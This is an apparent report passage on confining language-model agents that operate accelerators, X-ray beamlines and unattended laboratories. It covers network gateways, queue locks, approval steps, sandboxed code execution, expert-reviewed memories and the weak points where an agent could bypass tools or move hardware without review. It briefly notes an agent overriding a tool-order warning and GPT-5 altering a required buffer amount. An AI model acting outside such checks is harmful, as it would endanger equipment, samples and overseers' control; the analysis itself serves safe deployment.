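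At LCLS, an operator asked the agent to tune the machine. The agent set up a search in Xopt and Badger, using the results of earlier searches to choose the algorithm, the goal, the settings to adjust and their ranges. The X-ray pulses became substantially more intense, though the status paper gives no figure. Setting up such a search by hand takes up to 15 minutes.

At SACLA, people write the templates that define what an optimizer may change. The agent at LCLS proposed the equivalent limits itself, which gave it more authority. An operator can still review those limits, and the facility's own may be stricter. But the paper does not explain whether Osprey checks each value the optimizer sends afterwards. If Osprey does not, the ranges the agent chose become an important part of the protection.

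Facilities also differ in how well they can confine the agent. Du and colleagues point out that the accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source has one control system, with no boundary around each instrument. Osprey therefore relies on a list of permitted process variables there, with limits for each one, and protects less strictly against two programs changing the same equipment than it does on the beamlines.

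In October 2026 the project received one of twelve new Phase II awards from the Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The project will use the money to bring Osprey to more accelerators and connect it to digital twins, which are simulations that follow a real machine. In Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost*, Hellert predicts that dozens of facilities worldwide will eventually use it. Oak Ridge's summary lists "fully autonomous" design and operation, with automatic recovery from faults, among the aims of the wider effort, and approval of every write could not be the main safeguard in a system that worked this way.

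None of these accounts describes an accident, a beam loss or a blocked command involving Osprey. But they come mostly from the developers and their partner laboratories, and none gives a total number of runs, so the absence of reported failures is weak evidence of safety. Shared software could help every facility record rejected plans, wrong PVs and blocked writes in the same way, which would soon give the project far more evidence than any one control room could collect.

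### A staged plan for a detector at CERN

A proposal from the Warsaw University of Technology takes a slower approach for ALICE, an LHC experiment that studies collisions between heavy ions. ALICE's Fast Interaction Trigger (FIT) measures when collisions happen and signals the rest of the experiment to record, so ALICE cannot take data without it. When an alarm appears, the operator on shift may have to compare information from several tools under time pressure to find out whether the cause is a communication glitch, a wrong setting or broken hardware.

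In *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model to help with this diagnosis. They would first test it in a laboratory, then give it read-only access to the detector's control system. It could look up measurements, past alarms and approved documents but could not carry out any control action. The model would run locally on a network with no internet connection. Experts would give each document a period of validity and retire or mark outdated procedures, so that the assistant does not recommend an old fix for equipment that has since changed.

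The team would add "Quick Commands" only later. These are buttons that each run one procedure experts have approved in advance, such as resetting certain circuit boards. The assistant could suggest a command, explain its reasons and show the exact operations. An operator with the right permissions would then have to confirm it. Ordinary software would then check the state of the detector and block the command if, for example, the beam was in an unexpected condition or another alarm conflicted with the command.

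This last check can catch unsafe combinations of values that limits on single values miss, such as the one behind the accident at cERL. Experts can work out and test the safe conditions for a fixed command beforehand, which is much harder to do for a program that an agent has just written. But the ALICE-FIT assistant could not carry out a new measurement like the one at the ALS unless someone had already prepared a command for it.

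Mermer and colleagues also plan to collect evidence that the ALS paper lacks. Operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The team would compare the time needed to diagnose faults with and without the assistant, and use questionnaires to measure workload and trust. However, an operator may mark a plausible suggestion as correct before anyone has found the real cause. The team also hopes to reduce the number of manual interventions, but that number would fall too if operators overlooked problems. The plan includes no score that the assistant must reach before the team switches on the first command.

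## Language-model agents on the Advanced Photon Source beamlines

An agent is easier to confine on a beamline than on an accelerator, because each beamline has its own motors and detectors and a mistake usually affects only one experiment. Argonne National Laboratory has tried language-model agents on several beamlines at its Advanced Photon Source (APS). In their September 2026 deployment paper, Du and colleagues use that experience to recommend how a facility should limit such agents.

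Du and colleagues assume that an agent is a fallible operator that may misread its instructions or apply them in the wrong situation. Telling it never to move a stage beyond 5 millimetres makes a bad command less likely but can't stop one. The same is true of skills, the written procedures that an agent loads when it needs them. They therefore want every command to pass through checks that work the same way however the model behaves.

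### Limits from the hardware outward

The innermost limits, in the motors' firmware or the control layer, restrict travel ranges, speeds, exposure times and the rate of commands. Du and colleagues also want these limits to prevent dangerous combinations of instrument states.

The tool's ordinary code has to enforce other limits. In *EAA*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe such checks in Experiment Automation Agents (EAA), the agent software they tested at beamline 2-ID-D. Its tools return an error if a requested motor position is outside a set range, and the agent then revises its request. Because the agent may try other values until one passes, every position within the range has to be safe.

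The next check is on the network, where a program called an EPICS gateway sits between the equipment and the programs that use it. *Gateway Users Guide* (Evans, 2005) reports that the APS ran about 60 of these gateways. The main one gave people in the office building read-only access to the machine. Each experimental team also had its own gateway, through which it could read the machine's PVs but write only to its own. The gateway Du and colleagues propose for agents would treat them much like those teams, with read-only access by default.

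NSLS-II, the light source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, has a similar system for its human staff. PVs are read-only by default, and a person's user group determines which beamlines they may write to (Derbenev 2025, *Centralized EPICS PV Access for VDI Users at NSLS-II*).

A gateway works only if the agent's computer has no other route to the equipment and staff configure the gateway carefully. According to Evans's guide, a gateway started without a list of permitted PVs serves every PV. If the gateway fails to re-read its access rules, it returns to the default rules instead of keeping the previous ones. After every configuration change, staff should therefore test which PVs an agent can write to.

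To keep two clients from moving the same motor at once, the instrument lock has to be somewhere that commands from agents, operator screens, notebooks and scripts all pass through. A lock inside the agent's own software prevents conflicts only among that agent's commands.

Many light sources already have a partial version of this lock in Bluesky, a Python framework for running experiments. Its Queue Server accepts requests from many clients and runs one procedure at a time. Bluesky's *Run Engine Manager API* describes how a scientist can lock the server with a code before entering the hutch, the shielded room that holds the instrument, to change a sample. Agents and remote users then can't start scans or edit the queue without the code.

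However, a scan that is already running continues, so the scientist has to stop it separately. The documentation also warns that the lock is "not intended for access control", and it does not replace the personnel protection system. The lock survives a server restart, which helps if the scientist is still in the hutch. But if an agent took the lock and crashed, someone would need the lock's code or an emergency key to release it. Du and colleagues want a lock to expire safely in that case.

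The tools can also limit what an agent can do. Du and colleagues recommend giving an agent a single tool that takes an image at a given place, instead of separate commands for the motors, shutter and detector. The tool's code fixes the order of the steps, and the agent can't skip any. Another Argonne system, APEXA, divides 60 tools among five specialist agents, so the agent that moves motors has no access to tools that overwrite files.

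At the hard X-ray nanoprobe, beamline 26-ID, the agent's tools include a coarse scan, a fine scan and image analysis. Another tool runs any Python code the agent writes. That code could bypass the other tools by contacting the equipment directly, so the agent's computer needs its own limits. Du and colleagues recommend running the code under an account without special privileges, so that it can read only the files it needs, write only to chosen folders and reach only approved network services. Passwords should stay inside the services that use them. EAA can also run Python code in an isolated container, and by default it asks a person to approve the code first.

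Structured logs should record who made each request, the tool and values used, the result, the state of the lock and any override by an operator. These logs let staff work out whether a failure came from the agent's request, the tool or the equipment, but they don't prevent the failure.

### How the BAIT tool server handles reads and writes

Dozens of APS beamlines use the same software template, BITS, to describe their instruments, so one tool server, BAIT, can serve all of them. BAIT passes the agent's requests to the Queue Server rather than connecting to the motors or detectors itself. The Queue Server holds those live connections and runs plans, Bluesky's term for scripted procedures such as scans.

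The Queue Server runs only one plan or other foreground task at a time, and it handles each type of request differently while a scan is running.

| Agent's request | How the Queue Server handles it | Result during a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Read a device | As a background task | The agent gets the value |
| Set a device | In the execution slot | Refused |
| Add a plan to the queue | Stores it for later | Accepted, but has to wait |
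| Run a plan immediately | In the execution slot | Refused |
| Stop the queue | After the current plan | The scan finishes first |

Suppose the instrument is ten minutes into mapping a sample when the agent decides that the sample has drifted. The agent can read the stage's position without disturbing the scan. If it tries to move the stage, the Queue Server refuses because the scan occupies the execution slot, and BAIT returns an error with an explanation. This keeps the agent from spoiling the map even if its instructions never mentioned the danger. Once the scan ends, the same request will move the stage immediately, because the slot only blocks badly timed movements and does not check whether a movement is a good idea.

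The protection also depends on BAIT sending every write as a foreground task. The Queue Server can run permitted functions in the background during a scan if a client requests it, and Bluesky's documentation warns that background tasks may interfere with a running plan. An agent that could bypass BAIT and contact the Queue Server directly might be able to run a function that moves a motor during a scan, so the network limits are still necessary.

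BAIT's short list of tools leaves out the Queue Server's most powerful requests, such as uploading a script that replaces existing plans or changing users' permissions. According to Bluesky's *Features and Configuration*, a group's members can't run any plans unless staff define a list of allowed plans for that group. But the permissions restrict only the plans, devices and functions that a user can name in a request. The code inside an allowed plan can use any device, so an expert has to review the code before adding the plan to the list.

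Du and colleagues state two limits of this design. The Queue Server can refuse only commands that pass through it, so it can't stop an operator from moving a motor by hand or another program from writing to EPICS directly. BAIT also assumes that the Queue Server is the instrument's only controller, so a beamline where people often use other routes gets less protection. Some facilities have reduced the number of routes. *Self-driving Multimodal Studies at User Facilities* (2023) describes work in which NSLS-II gave people and AI programs a shared queue, and *Lightfall* (2026) presents a control platform whose operator screen and agent reach the hardware through the same software layer.

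BAIT also has no approval step. If the slot is free when the agent requests to set a device or run a plan immediately, the hardware moves at once. The designers left approval to the harness, the program that runs the model and passes its requests to the tools, because the operator works there and separate approval steps in every tool server could become inconsistent. If the harness doesn't require approval, the agent moves hardware without any review.

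Du and colleagues recommend that beamlines try EAA first as their harness. As described in February 2026, EAA lets users require approval for any tool, but by default only the tools that run Python and command-line code need it. A beamline could therefore easily let the agent move motors without review by accident, by connecting EAA to BAIT and keeping those defaults. In the deployment paper, Du and colleagues recommend a stricter arrangement for a future facility-wide system, in which the service that carries out a command also checks that an approval exists for that particular change. BAIT would be safer if it made the same check.

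Stopping a long operation is another weak point. A request to stop the queue takes effect only after the current plan finishes, so an operator who wants to interrupt a scan has to use the Queue Server's pause function. By default, even a pause waits for the plan's next checkpoint, although the operator can ask for an immediate one. The agent may also lose contact with a scan that is still running. Du and colleagues point out that the server may have accepted a request even if the agent receives no reply. The agent should check before trying again, because a repeated scan wastes beam time and could give a delicate sample a second dose of X-rays. It should also not report a scan as cancelled until the server confirms the cancellation.

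### Agents at the nanoprobe

The nanoprobe focuses X-rays to a very small spot and maps a sample point by point. Nobody may enter the hutch while the beam is on, so scientists already controlled the instrument remotely with Python commands. In *Operating advanced scientific instruments with AI agents that learn on the job*, Vriza, Prince and colleagues (2025) built a set of agents to write those commands. One agent wrote the code, another reviewed it and a third interpreted images, while an administrator agent ran the code and communicated with the user.

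The team tested several language models on three tasks, with four trials for each. The easiest was to scan a square 100 micrometres wide in steps of 1 micrometre. The user gave no start or end positions, so the agent had to work them out. The next task was to find a single particle in an image and move the beam to it. In the hardest task, the agent had to compare two images of the same area and pick a particle that diffracted X-rays well and was away from any clumps. One image showed which particles diffracted well, and the other showed where particles had clumped together.

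OpenAI's o3 was the only model that consistently combined the two images and located the particle precisely. GPT-4o did well with written instructions but had trouble reading positions from an image's axes. In the scanning task, o3 sometimes invented code, which the reviewing agent helped correct.

The system could also store people's corrections and use them in later tasks. These corrections helped the models choose the right function and parameters, but did little to improve how the models read images. This matters for safety because a misread axis usually produces coordinates within range, so the stage moves to the wrong place without breaking any limit. Teaching the agent more about the instrument's commands won't prevent this error.

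When Du, Luo and colleagues asked models for the coordinates of a crosshair in an image, GPT-4o was off by 32 pixels on average over ten trials. Three newer models, GPT-5 and two versions of Gemini, had average errors of around 10 pixels or less but took more than ten times as long to answer.

The same team used GPT-5 at 2-ID-D to focus a zone plate, the optic that concentrates the X-rays. The agent scanned across a thin line on a test sample, noted how wide the line appeared, moved the zone plate and scanned again. It started at −200 millimetres and moved in 2-millimetre steps until the line began to look wider. It then took smaller steps and settled on −193.5 millimetres after trying eight positions.

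Ordinary software, rather than the agent, calculated how far the image had shifted after each move. It also issued a warning if the agent called the tools in an unexpected order. The agent could ignore this warning, and did so once to repeat a scan that was too blurred to measure. This flexibility was useful, but if the order of steps protects the equipment, it would need to be set by a rule that the agent can't override.

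In another test, the agent searched a sample for a star-shaped pattern. It detected part of the star in its sixth image and stopped after the eighth, with the star slightly off-centre. The centre was already visible in the seventh image, and a person could have read its coordinates and moved straight there.

The 2026 demonstration at the nanoprobe was a single exchange with EAA. A user showed the agent overview images of a device with a diagonal boundary across it and asked for a fine scan around the boundary's centre. The agent fitted a line to the boundary:

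y = −2045 − 0.58x

The agent placed the centre at about x = 1000, y = −2624 and requested one fine scan there. Du and colleagues present this as an example of a chain that people can review, since the image, the line and the coordinates are all recorded. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in seconds, but must also look at the image to confirm that the line follows the boundary. The example shows how the parts fit together, but one exchange does not show how often the agent would choose the wrong place.

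### Errors over longer sessions

A study at NSLS-II gives a better picture of the errors that occur during long use. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with a team of Claude Code agents, totalling more than 50 active hours. One scientist directed the team, and a lead agent divided the work among specialist agents that operated the beamline, analysed the data and chose the next measurement. The agents reached the beamline through a separate bridge program that could be stopped at any time.

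The team kept every message and used language models to trace who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors. Agents caught most of them, but the scientist caught 8% to 18%, not counting the scientist's own mistakes. One of those mistakes was a value that was wrong by a factor of ten, which the lead agent noticed. These figures cover only errors that somebody found, and they come from one scientist at one beamline.

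In one case, the scientist caught an error that the lead agent had missed. The scientist had asked for a minimum distance of 0.01 millimetres between measurements, and the agent confirmed the setting, but the live map showed the points still on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The setting was correct, but the program did not apply it properly, and a specialist agent then fixed the code. At DIII-D, the software similarly failed to detect that ECHO's mirrors were unresponsive. In such cases, the agent or operator has to check a setting's effect as well as read the setting back.

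The scientist also found many of the other problems by looking at plots. In one case the measurements had moved towards the wrong type of crystal structure, and in another the analysis had assigned directions to data that contained no valid peaks. Every command involved could have been within the limits on motors and exposure times.

Luthra and colleagues estimate that setting up a basic automated experiment now takes about one hour, down from roughly six. The faster setup helps teams that have only a few days of beam time, but it is safe only if the scientist spends some of the time saved inspecting the results.

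### Drafting a plan or running it

B-PILOT, which Argonne is developing for beamlines in three sectors of the APS, gives its agent less authority than BAIT does. It is a graphical program in which users build scans, add them to the Queue Server and watch their progress. Users reach the agent through an optional chat panel called AutoPILOT. The agent can look up devices and plans, answer questions and draft a command, but a person has to review the draft before it joins the queue or runs.

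This makes the approval step part of the program, whereas with BAIT it depends on which harness a beamline connects. B-PILOT also works without the agent, so scientists can continue if the language model is unavailable. But the user has to approve every command, which would be tiring in an experiment that needs hundreds of small adjustments. Users may also approve a familiar-looking draft without reading the numbers.

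Argonne plans to let outside agents call B-PILOT's functions through a tool server. The chat panel's approval step would not automatically apply to these calls, so the server would need its own approval step.

SLAC's autoMFX project aims to increase automation at MFX, an instrument at its X-ray laser, LCLS. It combines language-model assistants, software that tunes the X-ray beam, and data analysis during the experiment. Lamouchi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ILLUMINE, Agents, and the Path to Closed-Loop Control at LCLS* that the team has tested the assistants during real operator shifts on access to devices, the shift log and the setup of data analysis. In July 2026 the team was planning a demonstration in which agents would help deliver and align the beam and analyse crystals, with expert operators still involved.

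The autoMFX team wants to judge the tuning by the quality of the scientific data as well as the instrument's readings. This could catch errors like the one at NSLS-II, where the setting looked correct but had no effect.

The team also proposes introducing control in stages, preferably at a dedicated test facility. An agent would first work in shadow operation, recommending actions without carrying them out. It would later control the equipment within fixed bounds. Staff could also try its strategies in a digital twin and deliberately put the beam out of tune to see whether the agent can restore it. Such tests would provide failure rates, which single demonstrations do not. Lamouchi and colleagues do not give a score that an agent must reach to move to the next stage.

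### Lessons that need an expert's approval

The 2025 nanoprobe system learned from its users without expert review. A background agent decided whether a user's message contained something worth remembering. If it did, the system saved the problem and the advice together and retrieved them when a similar task came up. The team added a filter that rejected memories too similar to existing ones, but nothing checked whether the advice was correct.

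Stored corrections can help a great deal. They improved the performance of every model on a laboratory robot that Vriza and colleagues also tested. But a correction can be wrong, or right only for a while. Suppose a user tells the agent to add 20 micrometres to every position because the stage has slipped. After staff repair the stage, the agent might still retrieve that correction and send the beam to the wrong place for the next visitor.

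The 2026 deployment paper cites this earlier work and adds a rule about how agents may change. An agent may adapt within approved bounds during an experiment, and afterwards it may propose a new memory or a change to a skill. The proposal becomes authoritative only after an expert reviews it. Staff must also test it, assign it a version number and be able to restore the previous version. Skills that move motors need an additional review.

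Each proposal should record the scientist it came from, the instrument, the supporting evidence and the conditions in which it applies. In the example of the slipped stage, a reviewer could see from this record that the correction was temporary. If someone later corrects the source of a lesson, staff should mark everything that depends on it for another review. Agents must never treat a remembered approval as permission for a new action. Du and colleagues also warn that agreement between several agents may prove little, because the agents may all have drawn on the same logbook entry.

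Accelerator staff at the APS have already followed this process. An agent running on Osprey searched two years of records to count how often each of the ring's beam-position monitors had dropped out. A system expert checked the procedure, and staff then saved it as a skill that others can run on request.

For the beamlines, most of this is still a plan. The central hub that would hold approved tools and skills does not exist yet. Argonne intends to link each entry to one fixed version of the code, so nobody can change it after review without an administrator's approval.

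The rule also does not cover EAA's optional long-term memory, which saves notable messages from users and adds the most similar ones to later conversations. Du and colleagues regard this as continuity between sessions and require a review only before such information enters the facility's shared knowledge. But a saved message that no expert has approved can still influence the agent's next command. To apply the rule fully, EAA would have to exclude unreviewed memories from any session in which the agent can move equipment, or at least show the operator which ones it has used.

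## Laboratories that run unattended: Berkeley's A-Lab and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

Beamline agents mostly work under a scientist's direction, but some self-driving laboratories run overnight with nobody in the room. Their software may therefore act on several of its own conclusions before anyone has read any of them.

The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate the A-Lab, an unattended laboratory that makes inorganic materials, such as oxides and phosphates, by heating mixed powders. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) outlines how it worked in its best-known experiment. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that includes compounds that are predicted to be stable but that nobody has made. Software proposed a recipe for each target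 based on published syntheses. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the product with X-rays, and an algorithm assessed whether the target had formed. If it had not, the software changed the recipe and the robots tried again.

The laboratory has since added battery tests and an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments. It now completes experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). People still maintain the machines and set the direction of the research.

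### A fault at night

If a rack jams, a sample spills or a starting powder runs out, the line stops. The robots can't always reset the line, so a graduate student receives an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem.

*AlabOS* (2024) describes the A-Lab's control software, which gives each alert a short explanation and a list of options. An operator has to acknowledge the alert, choose an option and do any work it requires before the program continues. The developers wanted people with little knowledge of the laboratory to be able to respond, so that its users could share the maintenance. But such a person may choose an option that restarts the line without finding out why it stopped.

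From home, the student can only use the software, the cameras and whatever the robots can reach. That may be enough if an arm failed to pick up a sample and only needs to try again. Refilling an empty powder supply or cleaning up a spill would normally need someone in the room. Even routine steps have required improvised hardware, such as a fake finger that the team attached to one machine in the early days so that the robots could start it.

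This handover is much easier than one on a tokamak, because a halted line can usually be left idle. If the student sleeps through the alert, the laboratory loses a night's work, but the system fails closed because the robots stay still. The delay may still affect the samples, since a powder left too long in a hot furnace can keep reacting. Someone then has to decide whether its result still counts.

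### The dispute over the 2023 results

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. In seven of the 41, the target made up less than half of the product by weight. Two more syntheses succeeded with human help, bringing the total to 43.

The claim depended on powder X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced atoms scatter X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each crystal structure produces a pattern of peaks. Software can identify a sample using Rietveld refinement, which assumes a structure, calculates its pattern and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match means the assumed structure could explain the data, but another structure might explain them equally well.

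Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four types of error in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and many samples had more than one.

| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
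| The structure used in the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are arranged in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main crystal database | 3 |

The most common error concerns whether two metals in a crystal are ordered, meaning they alternate in a regular arrangement, or disordered, meaning they share the same positions at random. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed ordered arrangements, but in most cases chemists already knew a disordered version with the same or nearly the same composition, and the team had not shown that its sample differed from it.

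Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide, is a good example. If nickel atoms replace some of the magnesium in magnesium oxide at random, the repeating unit of the crystal shrinks roughly in proportion. Its width is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in pure nickel oxide and 4.203 in the A-Lab's structure file. The share of nickel among the metal atoms is therefore:

x = (4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

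This is close to the one in four that the recipe called for, so the mixing and heating had probably gone well. But the ordered crystal would have produced an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had none. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the sample was a disordered oxide from a family that chemists have studied for years. The mistake occurred even though this was one of the syntheses that people had helped with.

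Five other targets were lead antimony oxides whose disordered versions had appeared in papers from the 1980s. Some of the metals in these compounds, such as tin, scatter X-rays almost exactly as antimony does, so diffraction could hardly have revealed an ordered arrangement even if one existed. Improving the fitting program would not have solved this problem.

The team's test for novelty had a similar weakness. It counted a compound as new if the Materials Project listed it as theoretical, meaning that it was absent from the main database of known crystals. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the crystal database lacks many known ones. The A-Lab could therefore make a known material, compare it with its list of targets and find no sign that anyone had made it before.

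Leeman and colleagues also object to looking only for evidence that the target is present. They want chemists to test whether known compounds, including leftover starting powders, could explain the same pattern. This matters even more in an automated loop, because the software stops working on a target once it classifies a synthesis as successful, and a wrong classification prevents further experiments that might have revealed the error.

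The critics had weaker data than the A-Lab team because they reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. They make a stronger case that the paper had not proved its claims than they do about what each sample contained.

### What the correction changed

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal reply, *Author Correction*, about two years after the original paper. They concede that readers could misunderstand the claims of novelty. They write that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they changed the article's text to match.

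They defended most of the identifications but removed one of the 41 reported successes, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 and finding four inconclusive from diffraction alone. Reviewers checked this re-analysis. The number of successes therefore fell to 36. If Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ no longer counts as a target either, the success rate falls from 71% to 63%.

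The change to the novelty claim matters more than the change in the count, because making a known compound automatically is useful but a much smaller achievement than discovering dozens of new ones in 17 days.

The two groups still disagree about the identifications. Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, because the correction does not specify whether a disordered version of a predicted compound counts as a correct result. If it does, the 36 confirmations do not address the critics' most common objection.

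The A-Lab could have passed every equipment check and still published the same errors, because the dispute did not involve a broken robot or a dangerous command. The software sends an alert when a rack jams because it can detect that a movement has failed. When it accepts the wrong crystal structure, no movement fails and no reading crosses a limit, so the line goes on to the next sample.

A laboratory that works 100 times as fast with the same error rate produces 100 times as many wrong conclusions, but people can't check them any faster. The A-Lab used the same algorithm to judge success and to decide whether to try again, so the loop had no independent check. A search for known compounds that fit the data would have provided one, as would a second kind of measurement for samples that diffraction couldn't identify conclusively. The manual re-analysis also allowed a verdict of "inconclusive".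 An automated laboratory could do the same and send those samples to a person before building on the results.

### GPT-5 designs experiments for Ginkgo

At the A-Lab, one team is responsible for both the software and the robots. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks divided these roles. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the experiments, and Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston carried them out. Customers of a cloud laboratory use software to run experiments remotely on its robots.

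The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and other chemicals instead of in living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure its amount by its brightness. In each round, GPT-5 filled in designs for plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 mixtures, each in four copies, along with control samples and known amounts of the protein. Ordinary code converted the designs into instructions for the robots and returned the results to the model.

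OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. Smith, Wong and colleagues report about the same total for the project in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, but they attribute 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds, which took six months.

| Round | Plates | What people contributed |
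|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Changed the stock solutions to make the results more consistent |
| 2 | 32 | Supplied the first results |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, fuller data and the paper with the previous record; improved the DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | Kept a similar approach |
| 6 | 128 | Selected designs by grading the model's reasoning |

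The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. For these measurements, people prepared the mixture by hand in small tubes, because the tubes let in more oxygen than the robots' plates. In the plates, the same mixture produced only about a tenth as much protein. The $698 figure comes from the earlier team's paper, not a side-by-side measurement.

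Part of the saving also appears to come from Ginkgo's procedure, which people wrote, rather than from GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the earlier cost, and the procedure normally fixed the amounts of both. Extract made up 25% of each mixture, compared with 30% in the previous record, and the DNA concentration was about 40% lower. GPT-5 still made a useful contribution by finding combinations of the other ingredients that produced more protein under those conditions.

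### What the automatic check let through

Before the robots ran a plate, a program checked the design's layout, controls, number of copies and permitted volumes, and whether each chemical was in stock. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as needed because some failed this check.

Only two of the 480 plates were found to have fundamental flaws after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had changed a required amount of buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells held more liquid than the procedure allowed. The team then added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres. Every well received only two sugars, glucose and ribose, and produced no protein.

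The 0.4% failure rate is for the model and the checking program together, although Smith and colleagues use these two plates to argue that the model rarely made things up. The model's own error rate must be higher, but the paper does not report how many designs the program rejected, so how much higher is unknown.

The plate of sugars also shows the limit of checking a design's format, since the robots could run it safely even though it was scientifically useless. The mistake was easy to discover because each plate included known amounts of the protein, and a mixture that makes no protein does not glow. The A-Lab had no equally direct way to measure whether a material was new.

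GPT-5's explanations for its results are less well supported than the measurements. In the last round, mixtures with the chemical spermidine produced a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.131 for mixtures without it. GPT-5 suggested that spermidine stabilises the DNA and the protein-making machinery. But the mixtures with spermidine may also have differed in other ways, and the cheapest mixture contained none. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible and want further experiments to test them.

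Missing information can also mislead the model. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. GPT-5 did not receive the actual incubation times until the fourth round, so it could have attributed the effect of a longer incubation to an ingredient.

### Who could refuse an order

The checking program could reject a design automatically. GPT-5 could not write new procedures for the robots. Ginkgo's staff wrote them all, and the model chose only the ingredients and amounts. Smith and colleagues wanted the model to work on biology instead of debugging robots, but the restriction also limited what the model was allowed to do.

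People also prepared the cell extract, loaded the chemicals and removed the used plates. When GPT-5's requests included chemicals that were not on its list, staff decided what to buy. Most of the suggested enzymes never arrived because the team could not find a supplier. Staff also supplied the DNA, so the model could not change which protein was made. This was probably the most important limit on misuse, since a laboratory that makes any protein a model specifies could produce something harmful. OpenAI says that the results may have implications for biosecurity and that it assesses such risks under its own safety framework.

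Ginkgo could therefore have stopped an experiment by withholding materials or declining to run a procedure. Neither account describes a person at Ginkgo who reviewed each design or a formal process for refusing one. Involving two companies adds protection only if the company with the robots applies its own rules to the designs it receives.

From the fourth round, GPT-5 also had a copy of the checking program on its computer, which could help it correct a design before submitting it. The laboratory still has to check every design with its own copy that the model cannot access.

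### Chemist Eye and the cost of frequent errors

A group at the University of Liverpool built a camera system to detect dangers that a design check cannot, such as a fire or a person lying on the floor next to a moving robot. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which monitors a laboratory with three mobile robots. Ordinary cameras monitor for people without lab coats or in postures that suggest an accident, and infrared cameras monitor for overheating. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, assesses the scene. If its output indicates a possible accident, the system alerts staff on Slack and prompts the model for places where the robots will be out of the way.

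The group reports that the system scored 88% at spotting hazards and 95% at making decisions. They tested it on recordings and simulated emergencies because starting a real fire would have been dangerous. The hazard-spotting tests used still images of volunteers who went without lab coats or who knelt and crawled to imitate an accident.

In the harder images, which showed up to three people and some partly hidden bodies, the better of two models recognised 97% of the simulated accidents but also raised a false alarm for 17% of the people who were fine. False alarms matter most because almost everyone is fine in normal operation. The model took about 12 seconds per image, so with one healthy person always in view, it would process 300 images and raise about 50 false alarms an hour, and staff would soon stop reading them.

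Requiring three alarms in a row would cut false alarms to between one and two an hour if the errors were independent. Often they would not be independent, because someone crouching at a low cupboard can look the same in three successive images. The system counts crouching, kneeling and sitting as signs of a possible accident, so even a correct description of a person's posture can cause a false alarm.

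The 95% success rate is per emergency, not per hour. In the accident tests, one model chose acceptable positions for the robots in 19 of 20 trials, but only when ordinary software had already removed the dangerous positions from its list. The other model did so in 8 of 20 trials with the same help. Without a list, both did badly and sometimes sent a robot too close to the accident or to a place that did not exist.

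If 5% of decisions are wrong, the chance of at least one bad decision in 20 emergencies is 64%. False alarms make this worse because they also prompt the model to move the robots. Fifty false alarms an hour would lead to two or three bad decisions an hour, and each alarm would interrupt the experiments.

Chemist Eye uses a simpler, fixed rule for a missing lab coat. Once the model detects the problem, the system stops the robots and plays a spoken warning, then notifies staff if the person still has no coat after ten minutes. This rule worked every time in the tests. But a robot that stops in a doorway can block the way to an injured person, and one that stops near a fire is dangerous because of its lithium battery. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues also warn that burning solvent can spread within seconds, probably before the robots could reach a safe place. A laboratory therefore still needs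 conventional fire detectors and extinguishing systems that work without the cameras or the model.

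## Authorising an agent by campaign or by operation: a chemistry instrument and an ion trap

At the Advanced Light Source, a person approves every write, but a laboratory that runs overnight can't work this way. Someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do. In a 2026 system at the University of Toronto, a researcher approves a whole measurement campaign once, and the agent then works within the campaign's limits. In another 2026 system, on an ion trap at Duke University, every command needs its own authorisation, though software issues most of these automatically.

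### One approval for a whole campaign

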